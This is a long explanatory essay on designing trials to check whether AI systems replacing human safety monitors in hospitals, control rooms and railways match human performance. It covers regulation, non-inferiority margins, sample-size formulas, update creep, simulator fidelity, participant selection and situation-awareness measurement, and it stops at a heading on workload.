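A hospital or power company could appoint a trained person, give her a stop button and have its paperwork in order, even if she would notice only one in ten of the system's failures. Such oversight is arguably not "effective", which would put the system in breach of Article 14 of the Act, but nobody can know this without planting failures and counting how many she catches. Asking her to stay aware of automation bias gives little assurance that she will catch more, since Mackworth's volunteers did no better when he told them to expect more signals.

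A better reply is that technical standards will supply the missing test. Vatn and Myklebust (2026) explain in *Human factors in the age of AI* that European standards bodies write a harmonised standard, the EU cites it in its Official Journal, and regulators then presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission included human oversight when it requested standards for the Act in 2023, so a standard could in principle set out trials, seeded events and pass marks.

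No such standard was ready when Vatn and Myklebust wrote in May 2026. Their example of a forthcoming one, prEN 18286, covers quality management, including documentation, traceability and risk management. A company could follow it without learning how well its overseers perform. They found no human-factors standards suited to developing and assessing modern AI systems, and call this a "significant and unresolved" gap. Both work at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and one of them specialises in human factors, so they may put more weight on such standards than an engineer would. Even so, a standard for overseers still needs a lot of work before December 2027.

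### What human-factors specialists asked for

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* made eleven recommendations in response to the US government's 2025 request for ideas for its AI plan. Four cover AI generally: companies should label AI output and its sources, the law should treat unmarked fakes as fraud, developers should expose and remove biases, and developers should be liable for how their systems perform. The others cover safety-critical uses, where the Society wants systems to explain their outputs, show users how reliable they currently are, raise clear alerts when a person must step in, and fall back to a safe state when they fail. It also wants developers to retrain operators after each software update.

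The EU AI Act has no test of this kind, and Recommendation 7 comes closest to one. It recommends trials in realistic conditions with representative users, who must show that they can detect the AI system's deficiencies and take over in time to avoid an accident. The trials must allow for people who are inattentive or busy with something else. The supporting text recommends safety at least equal to that of manual operation, both when the automation works and when it fails. An average over all conditions could hide a dangerous result, since good performance in the many routine hours would outweigh a few botched takeovers.

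In Recommendation 11, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society calls for systems that work without a human operator to pass a certification process, with data showing that they match or exceed "experienced, unimpaired humans", including in hazardous situations. This is stricter than its standard for systems backed up by a person, which have to match manual operation. The stricter standard is reasonable where nobody is left to correct a mistake, though the Society doesn't state this reason.

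The submission has no legal force and suggests no margin, number of participants or number of failures. The Society's members also do this kind of testing for a living. But their demand is practical, because an airline or hospital can run such a trial with existing methods.

### Average performance, a competent person or a fixed limit

Britain has argued for years about how safely self-driving vehicles must drive. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, put forward three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who answered agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed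 it.

The best argument for comparing a system with the average human is that we learn whether more or fewer people will get hurt. If a vehicle crashes less than the drivers it replaces, more people die while it is kept off the road until it matches the best of them. The *Automated vehicles* consultation cites research by the self-driving company Waymo, which reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel. Those are the company's own findings from American roads, but they show that a system can beat the average by a wide margin.

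The argument against using the average driver as the standard is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A vehicle could be safer than that average but still worse than a sober, attentive driver, so passengers who switched to it from a careful driver would be less safe. The government also considered a standard above "careful and competent", but rejected it because nobody had defined one that a test could measure and because it expected a higher standard to delay the deployment of safer vehicles.

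The gap between average and competent is probably smaller among professional monitors than among drivers, because employers select, train and license monitors. But even competent monitors get worse as a watch goes on, so "unimpaired" needs a definition. If monitors with the ordinary fatigue of a night shift don't count as unimpaired, the baseline will be better than the present staff's performance at four in the morning, and an AI system that would beat them at that hour could fail the test.

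A fixed limit avoids arguments about whom to compare with. Sherry and Bashatah propose one for people who must step in when automation fails. For each hazard, investigators measure how long a person takes to recognise the problem, act and bring the vehicle back to safety. They compare this with the time available before harm, and repeat it across a range of circumstances:

probability of failure to complete = responses that finish too late ÷ all responses

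Sherry and Bashatah would accept a probability below 0.1%. Such a limit can reveal when two arrangements perform equally only because neither works. Among accidents involving partly automated cars, they found ten rear-end crashes with usable data. In seven, no intervention could have prevented the crash, because the car was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late. The sample is small, and it includes only accidents, so it leaves out every successful rescue. But for hazards like those seven, comparing two human drivers would have shown no difference, which a regulator might have found reassuring.

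Sherry and Bashatah do not derive the 0.1% limit on late responses, and a trial would need about 3,000 emergencies without a late response to support it with 95% confidence. They suggest estimating the probability from simulated response times instead, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on how realistic the simulated times are.

A fixed limit and a comparison with present performance can also lead to opposite conclusions. If the present crew responds too late in 1% of emergencies and the replacement arrangement does so in 0.5%, late responses are halved but still exceed the 0.1% limit. If the present crew is late in 0.01% of emergencies and the replacement in 0.05%, the change meets the limit but makes late responses five times as common.

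### A railway line where the reference decides

In some cases, the Code of Federal Regulations adjusts "the previous condition" in the American rail rule, so it differs from the line as it stands. This can change whether the same product passes.

Suppose a railroad wants to install a new control system on a line without signals and increase traffic from 10 trains a day to 25. Because traffic would rise above 20 trains a day, and the present method is less safe than a standard traffic control system, the railroad must compare the new system with a line that already has traffic control. The regulators reason that a busier line would have needed the better equipment anyway.

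The adjustment can also go the other way. A railroad with an old signalling system may ask to remove it while proposing a new product. If the agency would have allowed the removal even without the new product, the product is compared with the line without signals, which is riskier than the line as it is today.

The costs below are invented, in accident costs per million train miles. The new system has the same risk in both cases.

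| Case | Line today | Reference under the rule | New system | Compared with today | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals, traffic rising from 10 to 25 trains a day | $400,000 | $200,000 (with traffic control) | $300,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Old signals that the agency would let the railroad remove | $200,000 | $400,000 (without signals) | $300,000 | Fails | Passes |

The first adjustment is worth copying when AI takes over monitoring. If a hospital plans to have one nurse and an AI system watch twice as many patients, the fair baseline is the number of nurses it would have needed for that many patients, not one nurse watching them all. The second adjustment is riskier to copy, because an employer could argue that it was about to cut the monitors anyway and so compare the AI system with having no monitors. The rail rule guards against this by leaving the decision on removal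 to the agency.

When an AI system would replace a human monitor, the monitor's current performance in ordinary conditions, including tired shifts, seems the best minimum standard, because that is the protection people would lose. An approval body should add a fixed limit where current performance is poor or where one miss could kill many people. A competent person's performance is a better reference where there is no current monitor to measure, or where the average includes people who break the rules.

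## How many people and events a test needs

Suppose a hospital stages 50 emergencies for its current monitors and 50 for a proposed replacement. The current monitors catch 45 and the replacement catches 40. The difference is not significant on a standard statistical test, so the supplier reports that the two are equally safe, although the replacement missed twice as many emergencies.

With so few events, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 4. This range is the 95% confidence interval, and "no significant difference" means only that it includes zero. Even if the replacement misses 20% of emergencies instead of 10%, a test of this size will find no significant difference about seven times in ten. Applicants who want that result therefore have an incentive to run small tests.

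### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new arrangement is worse by at least the agreed margin, and the applicant has to produce data that contradict it. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which is guidance for drug trials, writes the two hypotheses like this:

- inferior: C − T ≥ M
- non-inferior: C − T < M

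C is the performance of the existing treatment (here, the human baseline), T is the performance of the new treatment, and M is the margin. Investigators calculate a confidence interval for C − T, and the new treatment passes if the whole interval lies below M.

A small test now hurts the applicant. If both arrangements catch 90 of 100 events, the interval runs from 8 points worse to 8 points better, and the replacement fails a 5-point margin despite an identical score. But a replacement can pass a very large test that shows it is worse. If the monitors catch 90% of 5,000 events and the replacement catches 88% of another 5,000, the interval for the loss runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, which is within the margin. "Non-inferior" means only that the loss is smaller than the margin agreed beforehand.

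The FDA's guidance does not cover tests of a drug's safety, but the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers trials meant to show that a new treatment doesn't raise a risk unacceptably. It uses a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which gives an arrangement exactly at the margin a 2.5% chance of passing.

A careless test can still favour the applicant. If the staged emergencies are so obvious that everybody catches them, the two arrangements will look alike whatever their real differences. The EMA calls a trial's ability to reveal a difference its assay sensitivity, and warns that a trial without it is more likely to find non-inferiority falsely. Participants who don't stick to their assigned arrangement cause a similar problem. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch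 to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. In a monitoring test, this could happen if an experienced nurse walks past and points out an alarm the remaining staff had missed.

A test designed to show that the replacement is better does not have this weakness, because anything that hides part of the difference makes an advantage harder to show. If a system really catches 95% of events and people catch 90%, investigators need about 432 events for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of showing that the system is better.

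### The sample size for two detection rates

Each arrangement under comparison is an arm of the test. The number of events needed in each arm is

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>H</sub>(1 − p<sub>H</sub>) + p<sub>R</sub>(1 − p<sub>R</sub>)] ÷ (Δ + p<sub>R</sub> − p<sub>H</sub>)²

where

- n is the number of independent critical events in each arm
- p<sub>H</sub> is the share of events that the present human monitors catch
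- p<sub>R</sub> is the share that the replacement arrangement is expected to catch
- Δ is the non-inferiority margin, written as a proportion, so 5 points is 0.05
- z<sub>α</sub> sets the one-sided error rate α, the chance of passing an arrangement that is exactly Δ worse; for 2.5% it is 1.960
- z<sub>β</sub> sets the power, the chance of passing an arrangement that performs as expected; for 80% it is 0.842.

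If monitors catch 90% of events, the replacement is expected to do the same, and the margin is 5 points, each arm needs 566 events. The squared sum is 2.802², or 7.85, and the bracket is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Multiplying them gives 1.413, and dividing that by 0.05² gives about 565.1 before rounding up.

The formula divides by the square of the margin, so the required number rises steeply as the margin shrinks. That number also depends on how good the replacement really is.

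| Margin | Replacement's true detection rate | Events per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 92% | 263 |
| 5 points | 90% | 566 |
| 5 points | 88% | 1,706 |
| 2 points | 90% | 3,532 |
| 1 point | 90% | 14,128 |

A hopeful applicant who plans on 92% will run 263 events, and will probably fail if the true figure is 90%.

Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, describe software that does these calculations. One of their examples, with the same detection rates and margin, needs only 457 participants per arm because it allows a 5% chance of passing an inferior treatment. With a stricter limit of 2.5%, the software's default test would need about 581, slightly more than the simpler formula above gives. The approximation becomes unreliable when fewer than about five misses or five catches are expected in an arm, which can easily happen with very good monitors.

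With 80% power, a replacement exactly as good as the present monitors fails the test one time in five. Raising power to 90% takes 757 events per arm. When a useful system fails by chance, patients or passengers lose as well as the applicant, though an approval body may see this as the applicant's risk and not care much about it.

### What a five-point margin allows

A five-point margin can allow a large rise in missed events. If people catch 90% of events, a replacement that catches 85% misses 50% more, because the share missed rises from 10% to 15%. If people catch 98%, the same margin lets misses rise from 2% to 7%. The test plan should therefore state the margin in missed events as well as percentage points. Ruling out a 10% rise in misses when people catch 90% of events requires a one-point margin and 14,128 events in each arm.

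Medical researchers often accept much wider margins. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among trials that stated it as a difference in proportions. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, found a median of 10 points in 112 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, mostly of drugs. They then simulated 10,000 versions of every trial in their collection, including trials with other kinds of outcome, to estimate how well the margins screened out worse treatments. If half of the new treatments tested were worse than the old ones, on average 36% of those that passed would be worse. If 69% were worse, the share would be 52%.

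These figures count a treatment as worse even if the loss is tiny, and they depend on an assumed starting mix of better and worse treatments, which nobody knows. They are still a reason to ask why an applicant wants to replace human monitors, because a company that wants to save on wages has less reason to filter out slightly worse systems before the test than one trying to catch more emergencies.

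A wider margin makes a test cheaper. Under the EMA draft, though, applicants should not choose a margin because it is achievable. If no feasible trial can rule out a meaningful loss, they should admit that. They also may not widen the margin at the planning stage because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages. By that reasoning, lower staffing costs could count in the final decision, but they could not make a system that misses more emergencies "non-inferior".

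Researchers disagree about whether the margin is the same as the smallest difference that matters to patients. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that it is. In its draft, the EMA expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller. The EMA's position is stronger for safety monitoring, because a loss equal to the smallest difference that matters still matters to patients.

### When each person handles several events

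The formula assumes independent events, but nobody will recruit 566 control room operators and show each of them one emergency. Participants will handle several, and one person's results tend to resemble each other, because some people are more alert or better trained than others. The usual correction multiplies the required number of events by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of events per participant and ρ (rho) is the within-person correlation. If ρ is 0, ten events from one person are worth as much as one event from each of ten people. If it is 1, the other nine add nothing. With a detection rate of 90%, a ρ of 0.1 means that individual detection rates typically differ from the average by about 9.5 points.

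With ten events per participant and a ρ of 0.1, the required number of events rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each arm then needs about 1,075 events, which means 108 participants, or 216 in total. The table shows the number of participants per arm for other values, still with a 5-point margin.

| Events per participant | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 566 | 566 | 566 |
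| 10 | 83 | 108 | 210 |
| 50 | 40 | 67 | 178 |
| No limit | 29 | 57 | 170 |

As the last row shows, a test with a ρ of 0.1 needs at least 57 people per arm, however many emergencies each person handles. Long before a test gets down to that number, the frequent emergencies will have made participants better at catching them than they are at work. Investigators rarely know ρ beforehand, so they need a pilot study or a cautious guess. Where people work in crews, the calculation counts crews instead of participants, and the test needs 108 crews per arm, or 216 altogether.

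The events also need to vary. If all participants see the same ten emergencies, the test may give a precise estimate of how well people handle those ten but a poor estimate of how well they would handle others. This matters most for software that always gives the same answer to the same input. Showing it 20 X-ray images 28 times each produces 560 answers but only 20 observations.

Investigators should fix all these numbers before the test. The EMA draft warns that, without special statistical methods, recalculating the sample size during a trial can substantially raise the chance of wrongly passing, even if the people doing it don't know which arm is which.

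### Tests in which nothing goes wrong

Some tests are too small for any of this, and their supporters point out that nobody failed. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, give the exact limit on what such a result can prove. If the true failure rate is π, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − π)<sup>n</sup>. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

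upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The nuclear proposal to go from six control-room operators to three includes six test runs. Even if all six are completed without a failure, investigators can exclude only failure rates above about 39%, at 95% confidence. Fifteen runs without a failure exclude only rates above about 18%, and excluding a rate of 1% takes 299. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that the rule works well for samples above 30. For six runs it gives 50%, which is too high.

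A crew that fails 10% of the time will get through six runs without a failure about 53% of the time. Carter and Woolson caution against treating a therapy as harmless because a small study found no harm. They use the formula more modestly, to justify a larger trial. In one example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a new treatment causes hearing loss less often than the 31% expected from the old one. A few simulator runs without a failure can likewise justify a larger trial of a staffing plan.

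A requirement for zero failures can also fail good systems. An arrangement that fails once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the rate a 1% limit allows, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to 473. The applicant has to choose between the two plans in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the result looks acceptable gives extra chances to pass.

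### When one approval becomes the baseline for the next

AI systems change after approval, and each new version may need its own test. Suppose people catch 90% of events and an approval body accepts a replacement that catches 85%, the lowest rate that a 5-point margin allows. If the supplier then compares a cheaper version with the approved one, the same margin allows a rate of 80%. That version could miss 20% of events, twice the share that people miss.

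Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Losing the full margin twice in a row is unlikely, because a version exactly five points worse passes only 2.5% of the time. But if a supplier submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Smaller losses pass more often. A version that catches 87% of events instead of 90% passes about 18% of the time in a test with 566 events per arm, and about 75% of the time with 3,532 per arm.

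Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They tracked sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears, with a 5-point margin on each. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Every update looked acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared updates only with the latest approved version, both measures ended significantly worse than at the start.

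Comparing updates only with the original version caused a different problem. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Performance rose and fell almost as if every update had been approved, because a version much worse than the best one could still match the original. Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far and limiting the expected number of bad approvals over a period. In their simulations, this largely prevented the decline without blocking many good updates.

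For safety monitoring, the original human baseline should therefore remain the reference for every later approval, and any approved version that beats it should become an additional reference. Nobody can measure the monitors again once they have left, so the approval body needs to keep the original test events and a record of what they caught, somewhere that the supplier can't use them for training.

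Even a well-kept set of events becomes outdated as equipment and working practices change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the error guarantees of the earlier method hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. After a large change in the work, the approval body may need a new baseline, ideally measured on people who still do the job elsewhere.

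### Getting more from few people

Few workplaces can spare 216 trained monitors for a test. Investigators have three main ways to manage with fewer, and each can also mislead.

In a paired design, both arrangements face the same events. If they catch equal shares overall, the number of events needed is

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × d ÷ Δ²

where d is the share of events that one arrangement catches and the other misses. If each misses 10% of events, independently of the other, d is 0.18 and the test needs 566 events in total instead of 566 in each arm. If 7 of every 10 events that one misses are also missed by the other, d falls to 0.06 and the test needs only 189.

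This works well for X-rays, where a radiologist and a program can judge the same image without affecting each other. It works less well for a simulated emergency, because an operator who has been through it once will recognise it the second time. Investigators can have half of the participants start with the new arrangement, but this only balances the effect of learning between the arms. They can also write two versions of each emergency, but one may turn out to be harder. People who switch between arrangements in an afternoon also haven't had months to lose their skills or come to rely on the AI system.

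Seeded events make up for the rarity of real emergencies, but investigators can insert only the dangers they have thought of, and the AI system may fail on others. Frequent seeding also raises the human baseline above its normal level. If the remaining staff get seeded events too, the new arrangement will look better than it is.

Prior evidence can reduce the number of events the most. If records showed with certainty that people catch 90% of events, the test could drop the human arm and run 283 events with the replacement alone, a quarter of the 1,132 that two separate arms need. But records are seldom that certain, and conditions may have changed since they were made. The EMA draft uses the term "constancy assumption" for the belief that an old treatment works as well now as it did in its original trials. It calls for stricter margins where this assumption is doubtful, and for documented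 criteria for choosing past studies, because an applicant can pick the ones that favor its case.

Suppose a hospital's records show that its monitors caught 87% of events, but the hospital has since bought better alarms and they now catch 90%. A 5-point margin below the recorded figure would accept a replacement that catches 82%. A small human arm in the new test would usually miss the three-point gap between recorded and current performance, because investigators need about 900 events to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A small arm can reveal only larger differences, in either direction.

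### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

The plan needs one margin for misses and another for false alarms, and the replacement has to stay within both. Otherwise, software that raises an alarm every minute would pass, because it would miss nothing. Feng and colleagues also require an update to be better on at least one of the two measures, so that a supplier can't replace a version with one that is slightly worse on both.

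Requiring a system to pass two tests makes a good system more likely to fail, without making a bad one more likely to pass. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an equally good replacement passes both only 64% of the time. Giving each test 90% power raises this to 81%, but increases the number of critical events needed in each arm from 566 to 757.

Missed emergencies and false alarms need different margins, because uneventful moments vastly outnumber critical ones. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 checks per shift, one of them during a real emergency, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the rest, or about 50. A 5-point margin would allow about 100, and staff who have to investigate that many for each real emergency may well start to ignore them. It would be better to base the margin on how many extra false alarms staff can handle. If they can manage five more per shift, the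 margin is half a point, and the formula gives a sample size of about 29,800 uneventful checks in each arm.

Software can work through that many recorded checks quickly, but people have to do them in real time. At one check a minute, they would take about 500 hours, or less than five hours for each of 108 participants. But if each participant also has to face ten emergencies in that time, an emergency will occur about every half hour, far more often than in the shift the test is supposed to represent.

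## Scenarios, simulators, participants and measures

A test with enough events can still mislead if the events are too easy or the participants are the site's best crew. Two American guides cover these choices in detail. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually called NUREG-0711, sets out the criteria NRC staff use to review control rooms. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives similar guidance for equipment such as infusion pumps and defibrillators.

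The third revision of NUREG-0711, from November 2012, still appears to be current, since O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) refer to it as the detailed review procedure in a companion guide to control-room displays. The FDA revised its guide this year. According to Research Collective, a human-factors consultancy, the agency updated the definitions and deleted a recommended report outline but did not change the central framework.

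Both agencies require a final test of the finished product. The NRC calls its version integrated system validation. Crews work in a simulator of the complete control room, including its software, procedures and staffing, while the applicant measures whether they can run the plant safely. This comes close to testing a whole arrangement for replacing human monitoring. The NRC expects this validation whenever a change alters operators' tasks or how demanding they are. In the FDA's version, people like the intended users carry out every critical task, meaning any task that could seriously harm someone if done wrongly or not at all.

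A second FDA guide, in use since 1 August, sets out when a manufacturer must submit such a test. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, give the example of approved software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer changes how well the algorithm detects lesions but leaves the screen, users and training alone, it does not have to submit new human-factors data. That is reasonable if the question is whether doctors can operate the software, but less so if the software has taken over part of their monitoring. In Strigini and colleagues' model, the cancers that radiologists missed depended on which ones the software marked, so a new algorithm can change what people miss even if the interface stays the same.

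### Choosing the scenarios

The NRC asks applicants to sample plant conditions, operators' tasks and the circumstances in which people are known to perform badly. The conditions run from ordinary start-ups to accidents, and include failures of sensors, automation and displays. The tasks include monitoring an automatic system that matters to safety and taking over from it. The difficult circumstances include night shifts, poor lighting and a sudden burst of signals after a long quiet period. One scenario can combine several of these.

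Some scenarios should go beyond the written procedures. The NRC's example is a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive reactor water into the normally clean steam side of the plant. Radiation monitors on that side would usually reveal the cause. If they have failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other explanations. Operators can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but they have to understand the plant to find the cause.

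Here is an illustrative set for a control room where an AI system would watch the instruments and a smaller crew would remain.

| Scenario | AI system | Circumstances | What the investigators learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Works | Late in a night shift | How often people raise false alarms |
| Slow leak | Raises the alarm | Operator busy with another task | How quickly she understands and takes over |
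| The same slow leak | Stays silent | Operator busy with another task | Whether she finds it herself |
| Tube rupture with failed radiation monitors | Names the wrong cause | Procedures only partly fit | Whether the crew questions the diagnosis |
| Loss of outside power | Display goes blank | Smallest permitted crew, after two quiet hours | Whether the crew copes with a sudden rise in workload |
| Small fault during shift handover | Works | Two crews in the room | Whether the incoming crew learns of the fault |

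The two leak scenarios differ only in what the AI system does, so the difference between their results measures how much the crew depends on the alarm. Investigators can silence the system by cutting its output. If records allow, it is better to reproduce an event that the system missed in earlier trials, because an invented failure may be easier to spot than a real one.

Adaptive automation can change its role during a shift, taking over more tasks when the operator is overloaded or performing poorly. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes found the NRC's guidance good enough for general validation and for testing whether operators detect a failure, but insufficient for reviewing the conditions that trigger a change of role. Scenarios for such a system should move the operator's workload back and forth across the trigger point, where the operator and the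 automation may each act as if the other is in charge.

The NRC warns applicants against overusing scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to run on the simulator, or that follow a textbook accident. It also wants a script detailed enough that the scenario runs the same way each time, with the starting state of the plant, the trigger for each failure and the conditions for ending the run. The script should include answers for the test staff who play people outside the control room, since an improvised answer on the telephone can give one crew a hint that other crews don't get.

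The NRC bars applicants from training participants on the chosen scenarios and from using people who took part in earlier evaluations, so that participants can't anticipate events. It also wants each crew to get a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. With few crews, it prefers deliberate balancing to random assignment, which could easily give one crew most of the hard scenarios. Investigators should also include runs without faults and vary when the first fault appears in the others. Crews talk to each other, so a plant that tests over several weeks needs different versions of the same fault.

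### What the simulator has to get right

The NRC lists seven requirements for the simulator, which are worth considering separately because an expensive replica can meet some and fail others.

- Completeness: it includes controls and displays that the scenario doesn't need, since in real work they compete for attention.
- Physical fidelity: panels, screens and alarms look and sound like the real ones and are in the same places.
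- Functional fidelity: every control and display function works.
- Environmental fidelity: light, noise, temperature and humidity match the workplace.
- Data completeness: operators get all the information that the real plant would give them.
- Data content: the values come from an accurate model of the plant.
- Data dynamics: values change, and controls respond, with the delays of the real plant.

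The last two probably matter most in a test of monitoring. If a simulated tank drains twice as fast as a real one, the falling level is easier to notice and the crew has half the time to respond, so the result could be wrong in either direction.

The AI system also monitors the simulator, and it may perform differently there than in a real plant. Software trained on noisy plant readings may do unusually well or badly on a simulator's clean ones, and software trained on the same simulator may have learned patterns that occur only there. Before bringing in any crews, investigators should therefore run the AI system alone on recorded plant data and on simulated versions of the same events. If its detection rates clearly differ, its behaviour in the simulator is a poor guide to its behaviour in the plant.

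The NRC wants applicants to verify that the simulator meets the requirements before the validation tests start. One method it accepts is using a simulator that complies with the American Nuclear Society's standard for operator training. Investigators can also replay an incident for which the plant has records, such as a turbine trip, and compare the simulated pressures and alarm times with the records. They should write down beforehand how large a difference they will tolerate. If they discover a fault halfway through the trials, they must either discard runs or combine results from the faulty and corrected versions of the simulator.

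A simulation can also leave out too many people. *Best Practices for Human-in-the-Loop Validation Exercises* (Harvey, Buondonno and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes part-task studies, which might involve only air traffic controllers, from full-mission studies, which would probably link the controllers to flight crews in cockpit simulators. A part-task study is cheaper and can answer a narrow question, such as whether a controller notices when a conflict detector fails to give an alert, but it cannot show whether a pilot would have noticed the problem first and called the controller.

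Medical simulations are often simpler. A nurse might treat a manikin, but the FDA wants the room to include whatever could affect her use of the device, such as dim light, other alarms and interruptions. Where simulation is inadequate, manufacturers should test the device in actual use. A clinical trial can provide some of that evidence, though the FDA cautions that people in trials usually get different training and closer supervision than in ordinary work.

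### Who takes part

Participants should be the people who will do the job. The NRC calls for licensed operators rather than their instructors or the plant's engineers, with a mix of experience, qualifications and age that matches the workforce. It tells applicants to avoid members of the design organisation and crews chosen because they perform well. The tests should cover the smallest permitted crew as well as the usual one, since the smallest crew has the least spare capacity when the AI system fails.

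The FDA similarly excludes the manufacturer's employees, except in rare cases where only employees would use the device. It sets a general minimum of 15 participants for each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways likely to affect how they use it. A hospital monitoring system that nurses watch, doctors consult and technicians install would therefore need at least 45 people.

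The number 15 is based on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, which the FDA cites. Faulkner tested one piece of software on 60 people with varying experience, recorded the problems they ran into, and drew 100 samples of each size from the results.

| People in the sample | Average share of known problems found | Lowest share in any sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
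| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Testing with 15 people instead of 5 finds many more of the known problems, while going from 15 to 30 adds about two percentage points. But the known problems are only those that came up among the 60 participants. A problem that affects one user in 100 has a 45% chance of coming up among 60 people and a 14% chance among 15. The problems most like a rare missed emergency were therefore probably missing from the list.

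The FDA calls this kind of testing primarily qualitative. It says the purpose is to find and correct the parts of a device that cause mistakes, not to measure how often people make them. A test with 15 nurses can reveal that an alarm is inaudible from the next room, but it is too small to show that nurses with an AI system miss no more emergencies than before, for the reasons given under sample size. An applicant who offers a successful 15-person test as proof of no loss of safety is misusing it.

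The agencies take different approaches to training. The NRC wants participants to have the knowledge of experienced plant staff. It also wants them to practise until their performance stops improving, and wants the applicant to check this before validation starts. The FDA wants participants to get the training that real users would get, even if that is none. Because people forget, it also wants a gap between training and testing, which may be an hour for some devices and a day or more for others.

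The FDA's concern with forgetting should carry more weight for staff who will back up an AI system, although neither approach goes far enough. An operator may take over from the system in training and then not do so again for a year. Testing her the day after training shows what she learned. To find out what operators will still be able to do in service, investigators also need to test a second group that trained several months earlier and has worked with the AI system since.

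### Success and time as pass marks

The NRC makes applicants label every measure as either pass/fail or diagnostic. Applicants have to resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. Diagnostic measures help explain why something went wrong.

Task success and time make the best pass/fail measures because they connect directly to harm. In the leak scenario, success might mean that the crew closes the right valve before the water is high enough to damage a pump. The simulator can record both the water level and the time of the action, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Investigators should also record close calls, where a participant makes a dangerous mistake and corrects it in time. The FDA wants investigators to discuss these with the participant after the scenarios end.

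Each pass mark needs a basis, and the NRC recognises four. The applicant can calculate a requirement from the engineering, such as the time before a pump fails. It can also use an existing system's performance as a benchmark, use the typical performance of many earlier systems as a norm, or rely on expert judgement. When an AI system replaces people, the human baseline serves as the benchmark. Expert judgement is the weakest basis, since the experts may want the system approved.

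Completion time is a poor criterion for passing tasks that aren't urgent, and the FDA tells manufacturers not to time them in a validation test. A nurse who takes 40 seconds to read a display carefully may be safer than one who takes 15. The FDA also rejects asking participants to think aloud during the test, although it allows this earlier in development. An operator who has to explain what she is looking at will look at more things and is less likely to stop paying attention.

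### Situation awareness: freezing the simulation

A crew can succeed by luck, or because the scenario was easy, while having only a vague idea of what the plant is doing. Researchers usually measure a crew's understanding with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020) summarises the theory behind it, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

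In a SAGAT test, the investigators stop the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blank all the displays. The operator then answers questions from memory, such as what the level in tank B is, whether more water is leaving than entering, and which alarm limit the plant will reach first if nobody acts. The investigators compare the answers with the simulator's records, resume the simulation, and repeat this a few times.

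Suppose there are three freezes with six questions each, two for each level. The operator correctly answers all six questions about perception, four of the six about meaning and two of the six about what will happen next. Her total is 12 out of 18, or 67%, but the breakdown by level is more useful. She reads the instruments well but usually cannot predict what the plant will do. A larger display of current values would therefore not help her much, but a trend line might.

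The main objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. An experienced operator may not bother to remember the level in tank B because she knows where to look. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time how long she takes to answer. The questions can also change the behaviour they measure, because an operator who has just been asked about tank B will probably keep an eye on it. Endsley reported that the freezes did not affect how pilots performed in her air combat simulations, but those pilots were busy, and an operator on a quiet watch has more to gain from an interruption. Investigators can avoid the problem by measuring awareness in runs with freezes and detection in runs without them.

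### Workload: the NASA Task Load Index

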